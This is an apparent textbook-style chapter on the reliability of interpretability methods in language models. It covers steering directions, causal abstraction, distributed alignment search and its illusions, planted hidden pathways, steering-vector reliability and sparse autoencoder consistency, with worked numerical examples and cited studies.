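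*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), written at Anthropic's invitation, includes Neel Nanda's replication of the study's core claims in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda considers a related alternative, in which "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for Frenchness and the model adds "capital city" to it. He thinks the difference in timing makes this unlikely, although for some prompts in Qwen, exchanging the answers worked about as well as exchanging the intermediate steps. He also considers the directions approximate, and expects their errors to matter more when researchers change activations than when they only read them.

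Some uses of a concept don't depend on these directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers found the same pattern in eight passages.

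In the web example, it therefore seems fair to say that the model is "thinking of a spider", if this means that it has inferred the animal without naming it and uses that inference to reach its answer. The Spanish passages show why this description doesn't fit everything the model does with a concept. The experiments also don't show that the model experiences anything, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it does.

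### Different directions with the same effect

Many directions can change an output in the same way. For small strengths, the change in a logit difference is approximately

$$\Delta LD \approx \alpha\,(g \cdot d)$$

where $g$ lists how sensitive the logit difference is to each entry of the activation. Suppose $g$ is (0.3, 0.4). The direction (0.6, 0.8) then raises the logit difference by 0.5 per unit of strength, and the direction (1, 0) raises it by 0.3. At strengths of 3 and 5, both raise it by 1.5, even though the directions are 53 degrees apart. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, there are 2,047 independent ways to change a direction without changing this approximate effect. Researchers who adjust the strength until steering works make such coincidences even easier to find.

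A direction can also change the output indirectly, by causing later layers to produce another direction. Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations to build directions for the intermediate steps in 90 prompts. They split each direction into a part made up of token directions, which accounted for about 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping concepts along the smaller part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they repeated the remainder test while holding the relevant token directions at their normal values, the figure fell to 6%. The remainder therefore worked mostly by causing later layers to produce the token directions, which testing it alone would not have shown.

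Steering experiments need random directions as a control, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change the output. As with patching, a push that damages the model can also look like a partial success. The random directions should have the same length and strength as the one under test. In 2,048 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with $g$, so a small push along it should have about 2% of the largest possible effect. If the latent's effect is no larger than the effects of 100 random directions, there is no reason to think the latent is special.

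Makelov and colleagues used a similar control. They trained an SAE whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and edits made with it were significantly less successful. This is good evidence that the learned directions contain something useful for the task, but it doesn't show that their labels are right. A latent labelled "plural subject" would beat random directions just as easily if it actually represented "a plural verb comes next". To tell which label is right, a researcher needs to compare the latent with directions for rival concepts, or find an output on which the two labels imply different effects.

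Steering alone therefore shows that a researcher can change the output in a specific way by adding a direction at a given strength. To show that the model uses that direction for the named concept, the researcher also has to show that the feature activates when the concept is present, and that activations in its normal range affect what the model does with the concept.

For the latent in the running example, the researcher could use a verb with the same singular and plural form. After "The key near the cabinet lost", the model should favor "its" over "their". If adding the latent's direction at "cabinet" with a strength of 5 shifts the model towards "their", later layers are using the latent as information about the noun, not just as a push towards "are". This would be like changing the spider to an ant and getting six legs. If only the choice between "are" and "is" changes, she has a way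 to control the verb but little reason to call the latent "plural subject".

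## Fitting a causal model to part of the network

Patching a latent can show that it affects the verb. Researchers often want to test a fuller hypothesis, for example that the network computes whether the subject is singular or plural, stores the result, and later uses it to choose between "is" and "are". They can write the hypothesis as a causal model with a few named variables. If changing the parts of the network matched to these variables always has the effect that the causal model predicts, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed this approach since 2020.

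### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. A researcher thinks that it adds the first two and then adds the third to the result. Her causal model is

$$P = x + y, \qquad \text{output} = P + z$$

Ordinary inputs can't test this, because a network that added $y$ and $z$ first would give the same answers. The hypotheses differ in what should happen if someone changes an intermediate sum while the network is running.

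She runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (3, 6, 4), and gets 6 and 13. In the causal model, $P$ is 3 for the base and 9 for the source, so setting $P$ to 9 in the base run should give 9 + 3 = 12. To make the same change in the network, she runs it on the base input again but replaces the activations that she thinks hold $P$ with their values from the source run. An output of 12 supports her hypothesis. If those activations held only $x$, the output would be 8, and if they held the sum of all three numbers, it would be 13.

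Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the patched network gives the output the causal model predicts. If the two agree on 170 of 200 pairs, the IIA is 85%. The strict definition of causal abstraction requires agreement for every value $P$ could take, but researchers normally test only values that arise when the network runs on other inputs.

An IIA of 85% can mean different things in different tasks. With random digits, the base and the source have the same first sum in only 6.7% of pairs, so a patch that does nothing would score badly. For subject–verb agreement, the causal model might have a single variable $N$ for the subject's number. If half the sources have the same number as their base, a patch that does nothing scores 50%. An IIA of 85% then means that the patch worked in only 70% of the pairs where the base and source differ in number.

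### How DAS finds the matching part

In this test, the researcher has to know which activations hold $P$. Replacing individual neurons won't isolate $P$ if the network stores it along a direction that mixes many of them. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses training to find the direction. For a direction $d$ of length 1, the patched activation is

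$$\tilde{a} = a_{\text{base}} + (d \cdot a_{\text{source}} - d \cdot a_{\text{base}})\, d$$

This is the same edit as patching an SAE latent, except that it replaces the activation's value along $d$ rather than the latent's value. For a variable that needs several dimensions, DAS learns a rotation of the activation space, swaps the first few coordinates, and rotates back. The researcher chooses the number of coordinates in advance.

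The causal model provides the training data. For each pair of inputs, the researcher works out the output $c$ that the causal model predicts after the change. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write the loss as

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(c_i \mid x_i, \tilde{a}_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the base input and $\tilde{a}_i$ the patched activation. Training adjusts the direction to make the predicted outputs more probable, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs.

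In one pair from the running example, the base might be "The keys near the cabinet" and the source "The dog near the window". The causal model predicts "is", so training favors directions that make the network continue the base with "is".

Unlike a probe, which is trained to predict a property of the input, a DAS direction is trained to produce a particular effect when patched. A high IIA therefore shows that the search found a direction with the right effect, which is weaker evidence than the same score would be for a direction chosen beforehand for other reasons.

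### Two causal models of one network

Suppose the adding network's activation is ($x$, $y$, $z$), and its last step adds the three entries. No part of this network computes $x + y$ as an intermediate step.

The causal model with $P$ still fits perfectly. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 transfers the sum of the first two entries and leaves their difference unchanged. For the pair above, the source's sum is 6 higher, so the patch adds 3 to each of the first two entries. The activation changes from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 3), and the output is 12, as the causal model predicts. The output matches the prediction for every other pair too, so the IIA is 100%.

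But a causal model that adds $y$ and $z$ first fits just as well. Its variable, $y + z$, is 5 for the base and 10 for the source, so it predicts an output of 1 + 10 = 11. Patching along (0, 1, 1)/√2 gives (1, 4.5, 5.5), and the output is 11, as predicted.

Both causal models correctly describe how this network responds to interventions. However, a researcher who had tried only one of them would probably report, incorrectly, that the network adds two of the numbers first. IIA is more informative for comparing rival causal models than for scoring a single one, although rival models may score equally well.

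### When any algorithm fits any network

DAS normally considers only rotations of the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. A network might store a variable in a more complicated way, for example along a curve. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, therefore asked what happens if the alignment map, which translates activations into the coordinates that researchers swap, can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched to any network, under five assumptions:

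- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The argument relies mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input has its own activation, a complicated enough map can identify the input from the activation and calculate whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. After the swap, the reversed map can pick an activation that makes the network give the predicted output. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network provides only a distinct activation for each input and a way to produce each output.

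Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are reasonable but accept that some can fail. For example, a language model's vocabulary could in theory include words that no activation would make the most likely output, although this seems rare in practice.

They also trained such maps on a small network that receives four items and decides whether "are the first two equal?" and "are the last two equal?" have the same answer. With rotations, IIA dropped substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer stores the two comparisons separately there. With a flexible nonlinear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible map reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

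For language models, Sutter and colleagues used the indirect object task with Mary and John, and a causal model whose one variable records the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained Pythia models, which can't do the task. These models violate the theorem's last assumption, so the problem also arises where the theorem doesn't apply.

One reply is that the theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. In the experiments, the maps worked on new test sentences, but IIA was low when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences. A memorised table of names would produce this pattern, so testing on new names or nouns is a much harder test than using new sentences with the old ones.

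Another reply is to allow only linear maps, which blocks the proof. Muratore and Mathis (2026) use only linear maps for this reason in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a linear map's IIA rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the linear map was measuring something real, but they say they can't justify it formally, and their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy.

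Restricting the search to linear maps also assumes part of what researchers want to find out. If the network stores the variable nonlinearly, a linear search will miss it. If researchers allow more flexible maps, they have to trade accuracy against complexity, and there is no agreed way to do this. Researchers had the same dispute about probes, for which Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks. An untrained copy of the network can serve as a baseline here, as it does for SAE labels. But a linear map can fit an intermediate step that doesn't exist, as happened with the adding network.

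### A direction that works through a silent unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a different problem, which arises even with a single direction. They illustrate it with a network that copies its input $x$. Its hidden activation has three entries:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The third entry carries the input to the output. The first also equals the input, but the output does not depend on it. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0.

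Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 3. Patching $h_3$ changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 3), and the output becomes 3, as it should. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 also makes the output 3, but for a different reason. The base's value along this direction is 1/√2 and the source's is 3/√2, so the patch adds

$$\left(\tfrac{3}{\sqrt{2}} - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \cdot \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 0)$$

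The activation becomes (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The patch has changed the second entry, which is otherwise 0 for every possible input, and left the entry that normally carries the input unchanged.

The first entry of this direction differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output, and the second affects the output but is the same for both inputs, so neither would have worked alone. Combining them uses the difference in the first to change the second, which changes the output. Someone who looked only at outputs would wrongly conclude that the direction carries the input through the network.

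One could object that the choice of entries is arbitrary in such a small network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable rotation of the hidden layer makes the suspicious direction and the genuine one swap roles. They argue that this objection is weaker for a real transformer, because the rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

Their main real example is GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They used DAS to search inside an MLP and in the residual stream at the same layer for a direction that carries the order of the names. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from that MLP. The table shows how far each patch shifted the logit difference away from the correct name, where 100% means the model no longer favors either name on average.

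| What they patched | Shift in logit difference | Model chose the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing all of the MLP's activations didn't push the model towards the other name at all, but replacing them along one direction did. Many directions could produce this mismatch, because the MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output.

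The same mechanism could explain why editing a fact can work in layers where tracing doesn't locate it, as Hase and colleagues found. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple kind of weight edit. Such an edit can therefore create a new path to the answer in a layer that never stored the fact.

### Whether this is an illusion

Geiger and other developers of DAS responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They object to the word "illusion" and to the check in the third row of the table, which removes the part of a direction that later weights ignore and then repeats the patch. They apply this check to $h_3$ in the copying network, the one direction that everyone agrees is genuine. This leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it keeps only 20% of the effect. With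 a base of 1 and a source of 3, the output would be 1.4 instead of 3, so the check seems to reject a genuine direction.

This result depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled. Wu and colleagues leave it at its reduced length, while Makelov and colleagues patch along the line it spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1. With rescaling, the output becomes 3 for both the genuine and the suspicious direction, because this network's output depends on only one direction and whatever remains must lie along it. Without rescaling, the suspicious direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the genuine one. Either way, the check can't identify the suspicious direction in the toy network. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the output weights act on hundreds of dimensions.

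Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that the activations real inputs produce will usually vary partly in dimensions that later weights ignore, so we shouldn't expect a faithful direction to avoid those dimensions. They regard the suspicious direction as a discovery about the network's geometry, and compare the network to the formula $x - x + x$, which copies $x$ in two ways.

Finally, they argue that DAS failed in the GPT-2 example. The patch changed the model's choice in at most 4.2% of cases, compared with about 85% in some of their own work, so a researcher who relied on IIA would not have claimed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that reliably shifts the logit difference by half is important, even if it takes three such components to change the answer.

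The result for the whole MLP seems more important than the choice of word. Patching along one direction shows something GPT-2 small *could* do, which may be useful to someone who wants to control the model. But replacing the MLP's entire activation with the one from the other sentence doesn't move the model towards the other name, so it would be a mistake to say that this MLP passes along the order of the names when the model reads ordinary sentences.

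### Activations that no input produces

The copying network can't produce the patched activation (2, 1, 1) without intervention, because the second entry of its natural activations is always 0. Grant and colleagues argue that most common interventions produce unnatural activations. Suppose the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a circle of radius 1. Patching the first coordinate of the point (1, 0) into the point (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They prove that patching will eventually produce a point outside any shape other than a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measured larger shifts than ordinary variation would explain for three common methods: patching with a difference between averages, SAE reconstruction, and a version of DAS.

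An unnatural activation is harmless if it differs from natural ones only in ways that later layers ignore. Grant and colleagues call a shift away from natural activations pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or changes the network's behaviour in ways that the experiment doesn't measure. Which shifts matter depends on the claim being tested. For example, activating a hidden pathway undermines the claim that the network normally uses a direction, but not the claim that the direction can control the output.

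One proposal is to add a training loss that keeps patched activations closer to natural ones. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter model, it did so without reducing the accuracy of the interventions. This is a reasonable precaution, but it reduces harmless shifts as well as harmful ones.

### Planting hidden pathways

Researchers normally can't tell whether an intervention worked through the network's usual mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this by adding hidden pathways to four existing models. They set each pathway's threshold just above the highest value any of their prompts produced, so the pathways stayed inactive and the models' answers didn't change. After an intervention, they could switch the pathways off to see how much of the result depended on them.

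The two tasks were subject–verb agreement, with prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet", and pronoun gender, with prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", where the next word is "he" or "she". In three kinds of pathway, some individual units had unusual values when the pathway was active. In the fourth, every neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination of values was unusual. DAS was trained with the pathways in place. The table gives the share of successful DAS interventions in which the planted pathways supplied more than half of the model's preference for its answer.

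| Model | Gender, visible in single units | Agreement, visible in single units | Gender, within normal range | Agreement, within normal range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% | 17% | 7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 16% | 18% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 6% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | 25% | 38% |

On the gender task, DAS mostly found the planted shortcut instead of the model's own mechanism. The results for agreement varied much more. Liu and Chen think GPT-2's own signal for number is strong enough that the search would have gained little by using anything else.

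They also ran DAS without letting it use the directions along which the activations vary most, or the direction it had found in the unmodified model. If those directions contain the real signal, this search should fail. In GPT-2, it still succeeded on 12–26% of gender examples when the pathways were visible in single units, and every success depended mainly on a planted pathway.

These results show what DAS tends to do when a convenient shortcut exists. They don't measure how common hidden pathways are, because Liu and Chen made the pathways powerful and directed some of them towards the search's target answer.

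A patched activation's distance from natural activations doesn't reliably reveal the shortcut. On the gender task, the successes that needed a planted pathway were typically closer to natural activations than the genuine successes. Ranking them by distance gave AUCs of 0.21–0.46, worse than chance. One likely reason is that a small change to the activation is enough to trigger a strong pathway, while the model's own mechanism may need a larger change.

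Liu and Chen had more success with a test of later layers. They recorded each later neuron's range of activity in ordinary runs with the same answer, then reran the intervention with every neuron held within its range. If the model's preference largely disappears, the intervention probably relied on unusual activity. This test identified interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism with AUCs of 0.82–1.00 when the pathways were visible in single units. It was much less reliable for pathways within the normal range, with AUCs of 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models.

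They then applied the test to the original models, where nothing had been planted. They flagged an intervention if keeping the neurons within range reduced its effect by more than the typical logit difference on ordinary inputs. For standard methods, including unrestricted DAS, they flagged at most 0.8% of successes on any task. In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS often succeeded when it could not use one or a few of the main directions, but they flagged none of the 2,232 successes with one direction excluded. The model's own signal probably extends beyond those few directions.

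The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where Liu and Chen, with one main direction excluded, flagged 49 of 154 restricted-DAS successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on gender, all from patches at the final token. They describe these cases as candidates because holding neurons in place can cause later layers to compensate and exaggerate the effect.

The low rates elsewhere suggest only that pathways visible in single units are rare. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that were visible in single units, but at most 2.6% of those within the normal range. A real model could therefore contain many pathways that stay within the normal range without this test detecting them.

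Penalising unusual activity in later layers during training may help. In GPT-2, this penalty cut the share of gender successes that depended mainly on visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while DAS still succeeded 87–89% of the time. The penalty didn't solve the problem for restricted DAS, whose remaining successes still came almost entirely from the planted pathways.

### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

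In GPT-2's residual stream, changing the DAS direction shifted the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for replacing the whole activation that contains it. DAS also scores higher on CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, where its median score is two to three times the score for replacing the whole activation. Readers can easily take these higher scores as a sign that DAS isolates a concept more cleanly.

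Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a better explanation of how patching one part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching the whole. If we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part separately approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part's effect can therefore exceed the whole's only if the rest of the activation pushes the output in the opposite direction.

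In their two-dimensional example, the output is the sum of the activation's two entries, and switching from the base to the source changes the activation by (1, 0). Patching the whole activation therefore raises the output by 1. The direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) is about (0.92, 0.38). Patching along it changes the activation by (0.854, 0.354), which raises the output by 1.207. The rest of the change, (0.146, −0.354), lowers the output by 0.207.

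The real change doesn't affect the second entry. The part with an effect of 1.207 has a larger effect because it also raises that entry, which affects the output too. The remainder would lower the entry back down. So this part doesn't isolate the change better than (1, 0) does.

The same arithmetic applies to Makelov and colleagues' copying network. Replacing its whole activation changes the output from 1 to 3, while replacing only the component along the most effective single direction would change it to about 5.2.

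The usual DAS loss rewards directions like this, because it keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable. To test whether the loss is responsible, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions from the same starting points with a different loss, which penalises any difference from the effect of replacing the whole input (the full effect). They did this at the last activation before the output, where replacing the whole activation has exactly the full effect. Across 14 models, the median effect with the usual loss ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the full effect. With the new loss, directions typically had an effect within about 3% of the full effect.

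The whole activation might instead have too small an effect because it also transfers something that works against the concept. For instance, some of CausalGym's agreement pairs change the noun as well as its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz built pairs that changed only the number, and DAS still had median effects of 1.20 to 2.14 times the full effect.

Testing on new inputs doesn't solve this problem either. A nonlinear map that has memorised names will fail on new names, but a direction whose effect is too large will often have too large an effect on new sentences as well. IIA can also miss the excess, because if replacing the whole activation already makes the model prefer "is", a direction with three times that effect gets the same score.

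In the middle of a network, DAS can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation, which can make a place look important when it isn't. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the two methods at 18,221 combinations of task, layer and part of the sentence in six small models, and DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. In one movie-review task, replacing the whole activation at a verb in layer 10 produced 9% of the full effect, while the DAS direction there produced 86%. Much of the excess comes from attention. When they kept the attention pattern of later layers as it was in the base run, 58% of the total excess disappeared.

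DAS also changed the output in 4,300 places where whole-activation patching had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the full effect. But a map of every place where DAS works would include these places, and someone could mistake that map for the route that information takes through the network.

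### Checking a fit for the running example

Suppose DAS finds a direction at "cabinet" that changes "are" to "is" and back with an IIA of 95%, and the researcher has already excluded pairs whose subjects have the same grammatical number. She should then test the direction on nouns that weren't in its training data and repeat the search on an untrained copy of the model.

She should also replace the whole activation at "cabinet". The logit differences for the two original prompts were 2.1 and −1.9, a gap of 4.0. If replacing the direction closes 3.2 of this gap and replacing the whole activation closes only 0.4, most of the direction's effect comes from the search, and she has little reason to think that the model normally carries the subject's number through this activation. If replacing the whole activation closes 3.0, it is far more believable that the model normally uses the direction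 to carry the number. She could then test for one kind of hidden pathway by holding later neurons within their usual ranges.

None of these checks would establish that the variable is "the subject's number". Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA depends only on the output that the causal model predicts, not on its variables or how it is built. In their method, the researcher supplies only a list of possible answers and a rule for which one a patch should produce, instead of a full causal model. On an established benchmark, this performed about as well as the standard approach with the same amount of data and training.

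If the researcher renames her variable "the first noun is plural", her causal model makes the same predictions as before for every sentence of the form "The … near the …". DAS therefore receives the same training data, and with the same random start it will find the same direction, with the same IIA.

To distinguish between the two names, she needs a pair of inputs for which the names predict different outputs. She could use "The key near the cabinet" as the base and "Near the cabinets, the key" as the source, and patch the direction's value from the last word of the source into the last word of the base. If the direction carries the number of the subject, its value is singular in both inputs, and the model should still give "is" a higher probability than "are". If it carries the number of the first noun, the patch should make "are" more probable than "is".

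A variable's name comes from outside the causal model, even if the variable passes every test of this kind. For example, the variable in the earlier circuit could record either matching faces or matching shoes.

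## Whether findings hold for other inputs, other decompositions and other models

In the earlier notation, the logit difference between "are" and "is" equals $g(h, r(x))$, where $h$ is the latent's value and $r(x)$ is everything else that the later layers receive. A new prompt changes $r(x)$, so setting $h$ to zero may have a different effect. A retrained SAE may have no latent that matches $h$. A different language model has a different $g$. A finding can hold under one of these changes but not another, so each change needs its own tests.

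### Steering vectors on individual prompts

Researchers usually report a steering vector's average effect over many prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each prompt separately. They used 40 datasets of questions with two possible answers, one of which showed a trait, such as believing that no humans are watching. For each dataset, they computed a steering vector by averaging the difference between the activations for the trait answer and those for the other answer. They added this vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit difference between the two answers. A prompt's steerability is the slope of the line relating logit difference to strength, so a rise from −3 to 3 over that range gives a steerability of 2.

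On several datasets, the steering vector pushed the model away from the trait on almost half the prompts. An average can hide this. If half the prompts have a steerability of 2 and the other half have −1, the average is 0.5, which looks like a weak but dependable effect.

Part of the variation came from the layout of the questions. Although Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that the trait answer was equally often "A" and "B", steering worked better for one letter, and the favored letter differed between datasets. A general preference for one letter can't explain this, because steerability measures how much the logit difference changes, not where it starts. A vector named after a trait may therefore depend partly on a superficial feature such as the position of an answer. On other datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

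They then added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts mostly stayed easy to steer with the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama-2-7b-Chat and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. But average steerability was lower, especially for Qwen. Vectors also tended to transfer less well when the model's unsteered behaviour differed between the two kinds of prompt. This correlation was weak, but it is a problem for steering because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

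Both models are now old, and all the questions were multiple choice, so the exact figures may not apply to current models or to free-form text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering is less reliable under two conditions that a researcher can check beforehand: when the activations for the two behaviours overlap, and when the differences between paired activations point in inconsistent directions. For example, the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) average to a steering vector of (1, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.98 with it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) produce the same vector, but each has a cosine of only 0.32 with it, so the vector represents neither difference well.

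Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues report more encouraging evidence in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026). The directions they extracted for concepts carried over between languages. A direction that works in two languages probably doesn't depend on the spelling of particular words, unlike the "living rooms" latent, which was inactive on French text. But a translation keeps much besides the concept, including the topic and often the tone, so this result doesn't settle what the direction represents. It also doesn't show that steering works on every prompt. UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* lists adapting the method to specific inputs among the next steps.

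### The indirect object circuit on changed prompts

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small makes more mistakes in the indirect object task when both names occur twice, as one would expect if it discards the repeated name. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit itself on such prompts. They added a short sentence about Mary before "John gave a drink to", so that her name also occurred twice. In another version, they added a second sentence so that "Mary" occurred three times. The table shows the average logit difference in favor of the correct name over 200 prompts of each kind.

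| Occurrences of the two names | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| John twice, Mary once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| John twice, Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| John twice, Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit did well on prompts where its supposed algorithm should fail, and much better than the model it was meant to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers test a circuit, which is by replacing everything outside it with averages, including any connection that didn't matter on the original prompts. The original circuit has a route from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from the second "Mary", because the original prompts had no second "Mary". In the test, these heads can therefore detect only the repeated "John", so later heads always suppress "John", which is the right name to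 suppress. In the full model, one of those later heads divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

The researchers then searched for new circuits on the changed prompts. The new circuits contained every head from the original circuit, and their connections overlapped with the original ones by 92% when "Mary" occurred twice and 85% when it occurred three times. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That seems right for the list of components but is less clear for the explanation, because "discard the repeated name" doesn't account for how the model chooses when both names repeat, and the original circuit no longer predicts how strongly the model prefers the correct name.

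Even smaller changes to a prompt can matter. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports subtle differences between GPT-2's circuits for prompts that begin "When Mary and John" and "When John and Mary", although the answer is the same and earlier studies had treated the two as one task. The agreement circuit in pythia-1b worked across relative clauses but failed after an added adverb, so it is hard to guess which changes will matter.

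### Rotating two latents

Even on a fixed set of inputs, the same activations can have several equally accurate descriptions. Suppose an activation has two entries, and a simple autoencoder describes it with one latent for "plural subject", in the direction (1, 0), and one for "question", in the direction (0, 1). For now, the example ignores the sparsity penalty and the rule that latents can't be negative.

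Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees. They become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the new latent values are

$$z'_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z'_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

| Sentence | Original latents | Rotated latents | Reconstruction from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys are here. | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 | (1, 0) |
| Is the key here? | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 | (0, 1) |
| Are the keys here? | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 | (1, 1) |
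| The key is here. | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

For the first sentence, the rotated latents give 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) − 0.71 × (−0.71, 0.71), which is (1, 0) apart from rounding. The rotated latents reconstruct every row perfectly, but the labels no longer describe them. The first has the same value for a plural statement and a singular question, and the second is zero for both a plural question and a singular statement.

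This works for any number of latents. If $D$ is the matrix of decoder directions and $R$ is any reversible mixing of the latents, then

$$\hat{a} = Dz = (DR^{-1})(Rz)$$

so a low reconstruction error can't favor $z$ over $Rz$. Joshi and colleagues use the same argument to show why labels such as "speech" and "music" for individual latents can be arbitrary.

Here, an equivalence class is a set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. A quantity is identifiable if it is the same for every explanation in the class. In this example, each rotation changes the meaning of the first latent but not the plane that contains both latents, so reconstruction identifies the plane but not the first latent's meaning.

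A sparsity penalty can favor one pair of latents over the other. The absolute latent values in the table add up to 4 for the original pair and 4.24 for the rotated pair, so the penalty favors the original. But this depends on how often the properties occur together. If plural questions were twice as common as each of the other kinds of sentence, the totals would be 6 and 5.66, and the penalty would favor the rotated pair.

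A standard SAE doesn't allow negative latent values, which rules out this rotation. But it has room for extra latents, and adding a combined one for "plural question" lowers the penalty, as it did for "third person plural", whether or not the network treats plural questions as a separate category. Sparsity therefore narrows the possible decompositions but doesn't guarantee that the latents match the variables the network uses.

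Pairs of inputs that differ in known or unknown ways provide another kind of evidence. If some pairs of sentences differ only in grammatical number and others only in whether they are questions, their activations differ by (1, 0) and (0, 1) respectively. A method that explains each difference with as few latents as possible will then find the original directions. Joshi and colleagues describe such a method, the sparse shift autoencoder. If its assumptions hold, it provably recovers the concepts that vary across pairs, up to their order and scale. But if number and question always changed together, every difference would be (1, 1), and no amount of such data could separate the two. The same would happen with real text in which sentiment and topic always changed together.

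### SAEs with different seeds

Training with sparsity on a lot of varied text might lead real SAEs to the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a unique latent in another to maximize overall similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner by encoder direction and by decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

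Two SAEs for an MLP in Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 latents, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 latents, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no match in the other eight.

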